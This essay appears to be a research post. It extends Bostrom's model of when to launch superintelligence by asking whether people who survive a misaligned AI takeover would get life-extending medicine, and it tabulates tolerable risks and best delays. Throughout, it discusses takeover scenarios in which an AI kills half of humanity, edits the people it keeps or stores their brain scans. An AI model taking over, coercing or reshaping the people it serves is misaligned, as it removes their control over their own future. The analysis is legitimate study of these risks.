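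An agreement would also cover only what the negotiators thought to ask for. They might secure farmland, electricity and today's medicines without obliging the AI to cure Alzheimer's disease. The critic doubts that they could secure even that much. Farming now takes up 44% of the world's habitable land, and housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would still take roughly a twentieth of all land. The critic accepts that an AI might well negotiate, but expects the terms to leave people worse off than they are now.

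Someone other than humans, such as aliens who value human survival, might pay the AI to keep people alive. What the AI did about ageing would then depend on what these buyers wanted. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought that anyone willing to pay extra to keep people awake and alive, when storing them would be cheaper, would probably also care about their standard of living. Such a buyer would presumably want them to have medicine. Another commenter thought the buyers would have to be kind in an unusual way, regretting the loss of humans so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it. A buyer with such a specific interest in humans might be satisfied with a healthy population of mortal humans.

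The buyers might also arrive long after everyone now alive has died of old age. The AI could scan people's brains and store the scans to sell later. Soares accepts that this might happen, but expects most versions to involve a step most people would call death.

### Medicine would cost the AI almost nothing

The best argument that survivors would get medicine is that providing it would take very few resources. A resting human body uses about 100 watts of power. If the AI continuously used a hundred times that much for each of eight billion people, to run their hospitals and make their drugs, it would need about a fifth of a trillionth of the sun's output. The AI would also need to do the research only once, since it could copy a successful treatment for everyone.

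Sparing people at all would be the AI's main sacrifice, because it may delay the AI's expansion. In a comment on his notes, Greenblatt writes that even by giving humans an entire star a few decades later, a patient AI would lose very little compared with the initial delay. If an AI accepted that delay to keep people alive and then let them all die within a century, it would waste much of its effort.

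Medicine might still come late. An AI that wants to expand quickly would value its first factories and computers much more than the same equipment 20 years later, so it could put off medical research until it had plenty of both. Many old and ill people would die during that delay.

However few resources medicine takes, the AI would provide it only if it had some reason to. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrates this with an AI that scores outcomes in points. It loses one point for each human it kills. It gains 1,000 points from a star it uses for its own purposes, but only 10 from a star it gives to humans. It would lose about eight billion points by killing everyone, so it slows its expansion to avoid doing so. But it never gives people a star, because it would gain 990 more points by using the star itself. The commenter concludes that it would give people no more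 than they needed to stay alive and, plausibly, happy.

Whether "staying alive" requires a cure for ageing depends on how the AI scores a natural death. If it loses points only for killing, it gains nothing from a cure and has no reason to spend any energy on medicine. If it also loses a point whenever someone dies of old age, saving eight billion people is worth as much to it as eight million stars. The amount of resources medicine requires doesn't change the decision in either case. The argument that an AI would provide medicine because doing so takes few resources therefore works well for an AI that wants people to live or get what they want, but fails for one that only has a rule against killing.

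The commenter doubted that a misaligned AI would have even this much concern for people. The commenter thought that if some human-related goals did survive training, the AI would almost always satisfy them with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day, so it would have no use for the original people.

### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader version of this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI must care about people "in precisely the right way" to give them anything worthwhile, and that this is a narrow target. If an AI cared about people only slightly, its other preferences would also affect what it did for them, so it would not act like an AI that cared about them fully but had a small budget.

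They compare this with how humans treat nature. Many people want to preserve the natural world, but would probably remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit them to suit its tastes. For example, it might cure someone's heart disease and, in the same operation, remove their ability to get angry with it.

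Another AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine gives people whatever they ask for, within a limited budget and with no safeguards. Someone could ask for a cure for ageing and get it, but humanity would last only until somebody wished for its destruction. A third runs society by the values of the 2020s indefinitely, even after people have outgrown them over tens of thousands of years. They do not predict any of these outcomes. They expect a misaligned AI would probably not care about people even this much, and that if it did, the result would be stranger than these.

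*A lot of people want kids* offers an analogy from evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans invented birth control. If AIs care about kindness the way humans care about spreading their genes, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to find some equally empty substitute for kindness. A substitute for health might be a body that passes every medical test while the person is permanently unconscious.

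Christiano thinks the target is much wider, because attempts to respect someone's preferences usually involve asking them and leaving them some freedom, and an AI would learn very quickly that people did not want it to edit them. Soares replied that asking may not be enough, because people's preferences aren't very consistent. They could agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. A patient might accept a cure for dementia, then a better memory, then relief from grief, and after 50 more improvements have little in common with the person who first asked for help. But the discussion moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might change existing people instead of killing them.

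Since Greenblatt counts the most drastically changed people as dead, they would add to f and would not affect LS.

The narrow-target argument gives more reason to doubt that survivors would have good lives than that they would have long ones. An AI can misunderstand nearly everything people value and still keep them alive. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the AI that enforces the values of the 2020s, humanity lasts for tens of thousands of years, though they do not say how long each person lives. In another of their examples, a dictator rules digital copies of people until the stars die out.

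But medicine could make things worse for survivors by prolonging their suffering if the AI were spiteful. The commenter who worried about Christiano's message thought an AI might pick up other human tendencies along with kindness, such as enjoying power over others or the suffering of enemies. For selfish reasons, the commenter might prefer that such an AI kill everyone. Christiano considers spite much less likely in AIs than in humans, because an AI gains little from it during training.

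### Wild animals and pets

Humans have far more power than other animals and often spare them, so how humans treat animals is a rough test of these ideas. In nature reserves, rangers stop people from shooting elephants, but they don't usually treat an elephant that is dying of old age. Conservationists mostly want species and habitats to survive, and regard the deaths of individual animals as part of nature. Vets do treat some wild mountain gorillas, often for injuries from snares set by people. This is partly because so few gorillas remain that each one matters to the survival of the species.

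Pets get much more medicine. Owners vaccinate their dogs, pay for cancer operations and give them special diets when their kidneys fail. Researchers are also testing drugs intended to lengthen dogs' lives. If someone invented a cheap pill that let a dog live for 100 years, many owners would buy it.

But pets get this care on their owners' terms. Owners keep them indoors or behind fences and have them neutered, and breeders have given pugs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Owners also put pets down when the animals are suffering or treatment becomes too expensive. This fits the fear that an AI would edit the people it kept, and shows that such editing can coexist with real affection and a lot of medical care.

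The comparison with animals may be too hopeful, because human kindness to them probably grew out of instincts for looking after children and companions, which an AI might not have. It may also be too gloomy, because people could tell an AI exactly what they wanted and a superintelligence could probably provide it, whereas an elephant can't ask for kidney treatment and no ranger knows how to cure its old age. The animals do show that leaving a creature alive is little evidence that it will get treatment, which depends on whether anyone cares about it as an individual.

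### What neglect would mean

The effects of neglect would depend heavily on what the AI took from people. Survivors might still have hospitals, power stations and drug factories, or the AI might have taken the factories for its own use.

If people were living in shelters because the AI had made the Earth uninhabitable, it could not simply neglect them, because they would need it to provide air, water and food. It would also have to decide whether to provide medicine such as insulin. An AI that wanted to keep them alive would presumably treat at least the diseases that kill quickly. Whether it also treated ageing would again depend on why it had built the shelters.

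LS would stay near 40 years if the AI built mainly in space and left Earth's farms, cities and trade largely intact. Doctors could keep treating infections and heart attacks as they do now, and people would age and die at about today's rate.

An AI might restrict medical research more than medical care. To stop people from building a rival superintelligence, it might confiscate their most powerful computers and forbid them to train AI systems. It might also restrict genetic engineering, which people could use to make a weapon. These are among the tools scientists would most want for research on ageing. Soares considers it unlikely that an AI would spare humanity and keep it at a low level of technology forever. An AI that could assign several guards to each person would not need such a limit. With a guard in every laboratory, it could allow research on ageing and stop only work that threatened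 it.

LS would be well below 40 years if the takeover broke the systems that keep people alive. Around nine million people have type 1 diabetes, and most of them would die within weeks or months without insulin. Other people would gradually lose the protection of antibiotics, vaccines and safe surgery.

Around 1850, doctors in England and Wales had no antibiotics and only one vaccine, and a 30-year-old there could expect to live for about another 33 years. The world's median age is now a little over 30, so losing modern medicine alone might cut LS from 40 years to the low thirties. Social breakdown can also shorten lives. After the Soviet Union broke up, men's life expectancy at birth in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Heavy drinking and poverty caused much of the fall, and Russia still had working hospitals, so this is better evidence about social breakdown than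 about the loss of medicine.

Losing the food supply would be much worse. Modern farmers feed far more people than Victorian farmers did, and they rely on fertiliser factories, fuel and lorries that an AI might take or destroy. If half of the survivors starved within a year and the rest lived for another 33 years, LS would be about 17 years. One could instead count the famine deaths as part of the takeover, which would raise f and leave LS at 33 years, but the same deaths should not count towards both f and LS.

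Even a small chance of medicine could outweigh these losses in the average. If survivors had a one-in-ten chance of getting 1,400 years and a nine-in-ten chance of facing the famine, which would leave them only 17, LS would be about 155 years, nearly four times as long as people can expect without superintelligence.

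## Expected years of life under success, neglect and extinction

Bostrom's launch-now-or-never formula covers two outcomes, in which the launch either succeeds or kills everyone. If a misaligned AI took over but spared some people, their remaining years would also count towards the average. Adding this third outcome to the formula shows how much of the expected gain depends on the AI being aligned. The three-outcome results below extend Bostrom's formula and do not appear in his paper.

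### Adding the survivors

Without superintelligence, people alive today have an average of L0 = 40 years left. A launch leads to aligned success with probability 1 − p, and people then live for another LA years on average. With probability p it leads to a misaligned takeover, which kills a share f of people at once and leaves the rest with an average of LS years. Launching raises average remaining life if

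(1 − p)·LA + p·(1 − f)·LS > L0.

Suppose that the chance of a takeover is 20%, that a takeover would kill half of humanity, and that aligned success would give everyone 1,400 years. Success then adds 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120 years, to average life expectancy. If the survivors of a takeover age and die as people do now, living another 40 years on average, they add 0.2 × 0.5 × 40, or 4 years. If the AI treats them as well as an aligned AI would, they add 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,400, or 140 years.

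The calculations below compare three kinds of takeover. Extinction kills everyone, so f is 1. In the other two cases f is 0.5, which is Greenblatt's guess in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Under neglect, the survivors get no new medicine, so LS stays at 40. In the third case they do get it, and LS equals LA.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest chance of takeover at which launching still beats never launching:

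p < (LA − L0)/D, where D = LA − (1 − f)·LS.

D is the number of years the average person loses if the launch ends in a takeover instead of aligned success. With a prize of 1,400 years, D is 1,400 for extinction, 1,380 for neglect and 700 for a takeover whose survivors get medicine. Four billion people survive under neglect, but the average loss is only 20 years smaller than under extinction because the survivors still miss the extra centuries of life.

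### The highest tolerable chance of takeover

The table gives the limit on p for three prizes. The 60-year prize is Bostrom's case in which AI adds only 20 years.

| Average remaining life after aligned success | Extinction | Neglect | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | any p |
| 60 years | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 61% | 88% |

The last row uses the discounted values of the two lives. If people die at a constant yearly rate and future years are discounted at 3% a year, a life that lasts L years on average is worth 1/(1/L + 0.03) undiscounted years, which is 32.6 years for a 1,400-year life and 18.2 years for a 40-year life.

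With the full 1,400-year prize, neglect raises the limit by only about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who would launch at a 97% risk of extinction has hardly any more reason to launch if half of humanity would survive without medicine. Neglect makes a much bigger difference in the other two rows because an ordinary life is a large share of the prize, at 40 of 60 years in one row and 18.2 of 32.6 in the other. A takeover that lets half of people keep an ordinary life is then much less bad than extinction.

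Medicine raises the limit further in every row. If success gives people 1,400 years, no chance of takeover is too high, since even a certain takeover would leave them with 700 years on average. In the 60-year row, however, medicine adds only 20 years. A takeover would then kill half of the population while the other half gained those 20 years, so launching lowers the average once p is above two-thirds.

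Risk aversion, which Bostrom represents with an exponent of 0.74, lowers the limits in the last row further, to 35%, 52% and 70%. A fairly cautious person who cares less about distant years would therefore still accept a high chance of takeover, but would want to know much more about how the AI would treat survivors.

### Where the expected years come from

The limits determine when a launch is better than nothing, but they don't measure how many of the expected years depend on alignment. If the chance of takeover is 50% and aligned success gives 1,400 years of life, aligned success contributes 700 years to the average. Under neglect, the survivors of a takeover contribute another 10, so aligned success supplies 700 of the 710 expected years (98.6%). The survivors would have had the other 10 years anyway.

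The payoff claim, that the extra years arrive only if the AI is aligned, is therefore true under neglect but false if survivors get medicine. In that case, survivors contribute 350 of the 1,050 years, and aligned success contributes the other 700, or 67%.

The share of expected years that comes from a takeover depends on p, the chance of a takeover. Someone who puts that chance at 90% but expects survivors to get medicine would expect 140 years from aligned success and 630 from a takeover. More than four-fifths of their expected years would come from an AI that had disobeyed its makers and killed half of humanity. They could therefore think alignment will almost certainly fail and still favour a launch for the sake of longer life. If they expected the AI to neglect survivors instead, a takeover would contribute only 18 years.

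Under neglect, discounting makes aligned success look somewhat less important, because it reduces the value of long lives more than the value of the survivors' ordinary ones. At a 50% chance of takeover, a 3% discount rate lowers aligned success's share of the expected value from 98.6% to 78%. If the survivors have life-extending medicine, the share stays at 67%, because discounting reduces the value of their lives and of lives after aligned success by the same proportion.

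### If a takeover were certain

The three-outcome formula can test Bostrom's remark that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment is "plausibly as high as 100%". When p is 1, aligned success contributes nothing, and launching raises the average only if

(1 − f)·LS > L0.

If half of people die, the survivors must average more than 80 remaining years to bring the overall average above 40. Under neglect, the survivors gain no years and still average 40, so the launch cuts average remaining life from 40 years to 20. The remark is false in that case.

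With medicine, the average is 700 years and the remark is true. It would be true even if the chance of medicine after a takeover were small. If survivors had a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and would otherwise live for 40, LS would be about 81 years, just enough to pass the test.

The remark also depends on giving distant years their full value. At a 3% discount rate, a 50% chance of 1,400 years is worth 16.3 discounted years, while the ordinary life that people give up is worth 18.2. A launch certain to end in takeover would then make people worse off on average, even if every survivor got the best possible medicine. They would also be worse off with the 60-year prize, which would leave an average of 30 years.

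People of different ages could reach opposite conclusions here. At a 3% discount rate, the remaining life of a 20-year-old with 60 years left is worth about 21.4 discounted years, and that of an 80-year-old with eight left is worth about 6.5. A 50% chance of 1,400 years is worth 16.3 to either of them. So a certain takeover with medicine would be a good bet for the 80-year-old and a bad one for the 20-year-old, provided that the AI treated the older person in time.

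The remark is also in some tension with the rest of Bostrom's paper. He limits his analysis to what he calls mundane considerations and sets aside "arcane" ones such as aliens and trade between superintelligences. But on whether everyone would die, he cites Greenblatt, who gives two reasons an AI might want to keep people alive, one of which is trade of this kind, including trade with aliens. An analysis that leaves out such trade should use a higher value of f. If f were 80%, for example, survivors would have to average more than 200 years for a certain takeover to be worth it. Universal medicine would still pass that test easily, with an average of 280 years across everyone alive at the launch, while neglect would fail it, with an average of eight.

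### How long to wait

Launching AI at a given time may be better than never launching it but still worse than launching it later. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate of m0 during the wait, while safety research reduces the risk at a rate of r. To allow for survivors of a takeover, we can treat that risk as the chance of a takeover and let D be the loss if one happens.

Consider waiting a little longer when the chance of takeover is P. Deaths during the wait reduce the average by m0·(LA − P·D) per year, since LA − P·D is what a person alive at the launch can expect. People also live through the wait, which gives back one year per year. Meanwhile, research prevents some takeovers, which is worth r·P·D. The gain and the loss are equal when P has fallen to

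(m0·LA − 1)/(D·(m0 + r)).

Launching is better than waiting only below that level. If a takeover kills everyone, D equals LA and the expression reduces to Bostrom's.

In his case with a 50% starting risk, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. His death rate of 2.5% a year and the 1,400 years of life expected under success make the numerator 34. If takeover means extinction, it is best to launch after 9.4 years, when the chance of takeover has fallen to 18.6%. If it means neglect, the best launch is after 9.2 years, at 18.9%. If people still get medicine after a takeover, the best launch is after only 2.8 years, at 37.3%.

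The best delays for the other two prizes are usually longer. For the discounted row, the formula uses the discounted values of both lives and adds the 3% discount rate to m0.

| Average remaining life after aligned success | Extinction | Neglect | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 2.8 years |
| 60 years | 19.5 years | 15.7 years | 12.9 years |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 8.2 years | 4.8 years |

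The small difference between 9.4 and 9.2 years is easier to understand if we consider a takeover that kills nobody, in which an AI seizes power peacefully, leaves farms and hospitals alone, and never provides a new drug. If success gives people 1,400 years of life, this takeover still deprives them of 1,360 years each on average, and the best delay is 9.1 years. It would be almost as important to avoid as extinction, even though nobody would die sooner than they do now. Without discounting, a person who cares only about years of life gains far more from reaching the 1,400 years than from keeping an ordinary lifespan.

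With the 60-year prize, or with discounting, neglect falls well between extinction and medicine, because an ordinary life is then worth enough for people to care whether a takeover lets them keep it. If it would, they can reasonably launch some years sooner than if a takeover would kill everyone, but they should wait longer than if it would also treat the survivors.

If survivors of a takeover still get medicine, the best wait before launch is shorter, because a takeover takes away only half as many expected years. With the 1,400-year prize, the chance of a takeover at the best launch date is 37.3%, and a takeover kills half of people. The expected share who die is therefore 18.6%, the same as in the extinction case. Bostrom's suggestion that P(doom) could mean the expected share of people who die works here, because everyone who avoids death gets the full prize. It doesn't work under neglect,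 because at the best launch date in that case 9.4% of people die on average and another 9.4% survive without the prize.

A lower starting risk can remove the reason to wait. If the chance of takeover is 20% today and research again cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months if takeover leads to extinction and about six if it leads to neglect. If people would still receive medicine after a takeover, it is best to launch at once.

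Nobody knows which kind of takeover would happen, so it also matters how many years of life a wrong guess would lose. Suppose developers expect survivors to get medicine and launch after 2.8 years, but a takeover would kill everyone. Average remaining life is then 822 years, compared with 910 if they had waited 9.4 years, a loss of 88 years. If they instead expect a takeover to kill everyone and wait 9.4 years, but survivors would get medicine, the average is 1,013 years instead of 1,065, a loss of 52 years. Under these assumptions, wrongly expecting medicine is the worse mistake. If survivors have an even chance of medicine or neglect, the best delay is about six and a half years.

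All of these delays are based on Bostrom's high death rate. At the real rate of about 0.77% a year, if success is worth 1,400 years of life, the best delays rise to roughly 20 years for extinction, 20 for neglect and 13 for medicine. Those figures are somewhat too high because death rates rise with age. Still, the 2.8-year delay is not a reason to launch in about three years, even if survivors were sure to be treated.

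### "A factor of 2 difference"

In a forum debate about pausing AI, one commenter pointed out that an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. The commenter thought this might make "a factor of 2 difference" to someone who cares only about people alive today, presumably because that person would consider a takeover that kills half of humanity half as bad as extinction.

That is right if we count deaths, but if we count years of life, the comparison depends on what happens to the survivors. People lose LA years on average in an extinction and D in a takeover, so extinction is LA/D times as bad. If half of people survive and get medicine, this ratio is 2, whatever the size of the prize. Under neglect, it is 1.01 with the 1,400-year prize, about 1.4 if that prize is discounted at 3%, and 1.5 with the 60-year prize. If medicine and neglect are equally likely, it is about 1.35 for the undiscounted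 1,400-year prize.

The same ratio affects how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies. When the risk is small, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point justifies about 16 months of delay at today's death rate. Cutting the chance of a takeover by the same amount justifies nearly as long a delay if survivors get no medicine, but only about eight months if they do.

The commenter also guessed that a well-timed pause of five years could halve the risk. That would remove about 13% of the remaining risk each year, a little faster than Bostrom's 10% case. If success brings 1,400 years of life and people die at Bostrom's rate, such a pause is better than an immediate launch when the starting risk is above 20% in the extinction case, 21% in the neglect case or 41% in the medicine case. At today's death rate, those thresholds fall to about 7%, 7% and 13%. Someone who expects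 medicine can therefore tolerate about twice as much risk before pausing as someone who expects neglect or extinction.

Ordinary caution may lead to much lower limits on risk than any of these formulas. The same commenter guessed that, even when delay does nothing to make AI safer, most people who care about those now alive would put off AI indefinitely if it would kill more than about 5% to 20% of humanity on average. If a takeover kills half of people, this corresponds to a 10% to 40% chance of takeover. The commenter was unsure of these numbers and thought typical people might accept even less risk.

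### How much rests on guesses

Binder (2021) writes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that any numerical estimate of how much AI risk it is best to accept is "necessarily very speculative". The three-outcome formula requires even more guesses than a model with only success and extinction, because it adds f and LS.

With the 1,400-year prize, the value of f matters little if the survivors would get no medicine, since they add at most 20 years to the average whether f is 50% or 90%. But it matters a great deal if they would be treated. At John Clark Levin's estimate of about 89%, the best delay with medicine rises from 2.8 years to 8.3, close to the delay for extinction. A supporter of speed who relies on a survivable takeover therefore has to argue both that many people would live through it and that the AI would let them have long lives.

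Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even greater risks. Spreading AI safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, he added, because a technique that made a launch somewhat safer might persuade a selfish developer to go ahead while the danger to everyone else was still high. The hope of receiving medicine even after an AI takeover could also lead a developer to accept more risk. In the case with a 50% starting risk, a developer confident of receiving it would launch at a 37% chance of takeover instead of 19%.

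### Deaths, freedom and future people

If a takeover with medicine were certain, about four billion people would die at once and the other four billion would live for an average of 1,400 years. The average across everyone would be 700 years, compared with 40. The formula gives this launch the same value as a coin flip that would either kill everyone or treat everyone. It also ignores the grief of survivors whose families had died.

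The calculation also leaves out the value of freedom. Greenblatt notes that humans who survived a takeover would still have lost power over their future. One way to account for this is to count each year under the AI's rule as less than a full year. If survivors got medicine but valued a year without freedom half as much as a year with it, their 1,400 years would count as 700. The best delay in the 50% case would then be 6.6 years instead of 2.8, almost the same as if survivors had only an even chance of getting medicine.

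Some lives might be worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that nearly aligned AI would typically leave large numbers of people in inescapable servitude, especially if powerful people aligned the AI to themselves. Another replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the danger of sadism. The first commenter answered that powerful people often want to feel dominant, whether or not they profit from it.

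Suppose that half of all people survived a takeover, lived for 1,400 years, and found each year as bad as an ordinary year is good. The limit on p would fall to 65%, compared with 97% for extinction. If the AI neglected those survivors and let them die after 40 years, the limit would be about 96%. Curing ageing would therefore make the outcome worse if the AI were cruel.

The formula also gives no weight to people who do not yet exist, an omission Häggström criticises in Bostrom's paper. This matters more if survivors of a takeover get medicine. The chance that humans lose control of the future, on the date that is best for the living in the 50% case, is then 37%, about twice what it would be if a takeover killed everyone. Greenblatt estimates that a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, which implies a 9% chance that no later generations live at all.

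## Longer lives without superintelligence

Even without superintelligence, medicine could raise L0, the average number of years people have left, above 40. People would then gain less from a risky launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think sick and dying people would very likely have better odds if humanity gave up the race to superintelligence. Instead, they want to speed up ordinary biomedical research, AI for narrow medical tasks, and brain preservation. General AI that stops short of superintelligence might also help, but they would reject it as a step towards superintelligence.

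### Ordinary medical research

Global life expectancy at birth rose by about six years between 2000 and 2019, or roughly four months per year. Much of the rise came from fewer deaths in childhood and better treatment for HIV, so a healthy 50-year-old gained less than that. Some further gains need no new science. People in Japan live more than ten years longer than the world average, and billions of people could gain some of those years if their countries matched Japan's medical care and living conditions.

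Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in new treatments such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines. These could help people with the diseases they treat, but Ashwin and colleagues calculate that even eliminating every age-related disease would add only 17.4 years of life.

### Drugs designed with AI

A narrow medical AI does one job, such as finding a protein that drives a disease or designing a molecule to block that protein. It does not need to be able to run a company or plan a takeover.

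According to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), few of these drugs have reached human trials. Those tested so far tend to do better than conventional drugs in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug did not get past an early trial.

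Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has done better. The disease scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. The trial mainly tested safety. In each drug group, between 72% and 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo.

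The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in those on the placebo. But these estimates are very uncertain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 ml for the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 ml, and the true gain could be smaller.

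A larger trial is now under way. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a plan to compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. When Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September, the lead investigator said that under favourable conditions approval would take three to four years from the start of the trial. Patients might therefore get the drug in 2029 or 2030.

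Insilico found the molecule in 18 months, a step that usually takes three to five years according to *TechBio 3.0*. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself. Even if the figure is right, AI saved at most three and a half years of a process that Bilodeau says can take up to 15 years.

The strongest results so far are for zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with about 30% on an older drug, apremilast, and 12% on a placebo. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a third trial, in which 301 patients took zasocitinib and 303 took the newer drug deucravacitinib. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of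 patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the US drug regulator had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026. The tracker lists early 2027 as the expected date for a decision on zasocitinib. It notes that people disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as such a drug, because its designers combined machine learning with physics simulations.

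These two drugs target diseases that affect less than 1% of the world's population. Psoriasis affects 64 million people (Everson, 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*) and is rarely fatal. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis affects about five million (PUMCH, 2025, *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Narrow AI could help many more people if it produced hundreds of such drugs, but each would need its own trials.

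### Trials against ageing

A drug that slowed ageing could help almost everyone, but there is little evidence from humans. Some of it comes from the ageing clocks used in the rentosertib trial, which Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) presents as a model for testing drugs against a disease and ageing at the same time. But the readings cover only 12 weeks, and they may reflect healthier lungs rather than slower ageing.

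Other researchers are testing old drugs. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients, lengthens the lives of mice. In the PEARL trial, which reported in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo. The drug made no significant difference to the main measure, fat around the organs, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The organisers of another proposed trial, TAME, spent years looking for money. It would give the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for around six years, and count how many died or developed diseases such as cancer and dementia.

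### Whether medicine needs general AI

In a debate about pausing AI, one commenter suggested speeding up tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down the general language models that worry people. Barnett replied that medical AI alone would probably not be enough to reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease, because medicine depends on the rest of the economy. He wrote that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed an industry to produce liquid helium at scale. He expects general AI agents that can do many kinds of jobs to improve health far more than AlphaFold.

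His argument is stronger for some treatments than for others. If a narrow AI designs a good molecule, existing factories can make the pills and existing hospitals can test them. Regrowing an old person's organs might need machines and supply chains that nobody has built.

But Barnett's argument doesn't show that medicine needs superintelligence. AI agents that could replace ordinary engineers, factory planners and trial managers would supply much of what he says is missing. He would answer that the abilities that make these agents useful also make them dangerous, so developers can't remove the danger without making them less useful. Someone who wants to stop at this level of AI would therefore need a way to control these agents and prevent others from building more capable ones.

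Bostrom doubts that systems just short of full capability would cut deaths quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. Rentosertib's timetable supports this view. He thinks the death rate around that time is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, since such systems could help people make bioweapons, launch swarms of autonomous drones or start a major war. In his model, doubling the death rate modestly shortens the best pause.

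### Preserving brains for later

Brain preservation uses chemicals, cold or both to try to keep the structure of a dying person's brain intact until medicine can restore them to health. Cryonics is the best-known form. Supporters argue that memories and personality depend mainly on the pattern of connections between neurons, which can outlast a pause in brain activity. Surgeons already cool some patients until their brains are electrically silent, and the patients later wake with their memories.

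In 2018, a team won a prize for preserving a whole pig brain so well that the connections between its neurons remained visible under an electron microscope. But the method uses a fixative that bonds the tissue together, so warming the brain would not revive it. Doctors would have to repair it molecule by molecule, or scan it and run a copy on a computer, which some people would not regard as survival. No one has brought a preserved mammal back to life or read a memory from a preserved brain.

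In surveys by researchers who favour preservation, the median neuroscientist gave a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories, and doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. Those estimates assume good preservation, but many people die suddenly or far from any technician, and others die after dementia has destroyed much of what they would want to save.

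Preserving people at death for later revival could in principle reach most people who die, but only a few hundred have been preserved. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom thought there was a "somewhat decent chance" that preservation methods had already been good enough for decades. He said uptake was negligible, partly because a revived person would have missed years of life with everyone they knew.

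A commenter there pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic also supports cryonics. If revival brings 1,400 years of life, even a 3% chance of it gives someone who would otherwise die 42 expected years, and taking that chance endangers nobody else.

But preservation may only postpone the need for advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI capable of offering immortality could also restore a well-preserved brain. A misaligned AI that killed or neglected the living would presumably not revive the dead, so preserved people may also need the AI to be aligned.

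Yudkowsky and Soares say that preservation gives a dying person better odds than a rogue superintelligence. That is plausible, but the person doesn't know in advance whether the superintelligence will be rogue. Suppose an aligned AI launched today would cure them in time, and a misaligned one would kill them. Their chance of a cure is then 1 − p, where p is the chance of a takeover. If preservation offers a 25% chance of revival and a later launch is certain to succeed, waiting gives better odds only when p is above 75%. Yudkowsky and Soares think p is well above that. Someone who puts p at 20% would prefer the launch, at least for the patient's sake.

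### What a lower death rate would do to the case for speed

Bostrom's formulas show how much longer people should wait to launch superintelligence if other medicine kept them alive. The table below extends the undiscounted version of his timing model, using a 50% starting risk and safety research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A successful launch still brings 1,400 years of life, and a failed one kills everyone. The table assumes that the better medicine is available from the start.

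| Average remaining life without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 57 years (no age-related disease) | 96% | 12.4 years | 13.6% |
| 80 years | 94% | 15.3 years | 10% |
| 400 years (death rate down 90%) | 71% | 32.3 years | 1.7% |
| 1,400 years | 0% | no launch | none |

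Eliminating every age-related disease would lengthen the best delay by only three years, because lives without superintelligence would still be very short compared with those it could offer. Brain preservation would have about the same effect if everyone who died during the wait had a 25% chance of revival after a successful launch. In the last row, superintelligence offers no extra years, so any risk of death is too high for someone who cares only about length of life.

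Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, they might prefer to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, when safety research had made the risk minimal. The wait would then carry only the death risk of waiting less than ten years now. Five years at the full death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years at the full rate. At the 2.5% annual death rate in his model, about 21% of people would die during the wait, compared with 71% if the decline did not slow.

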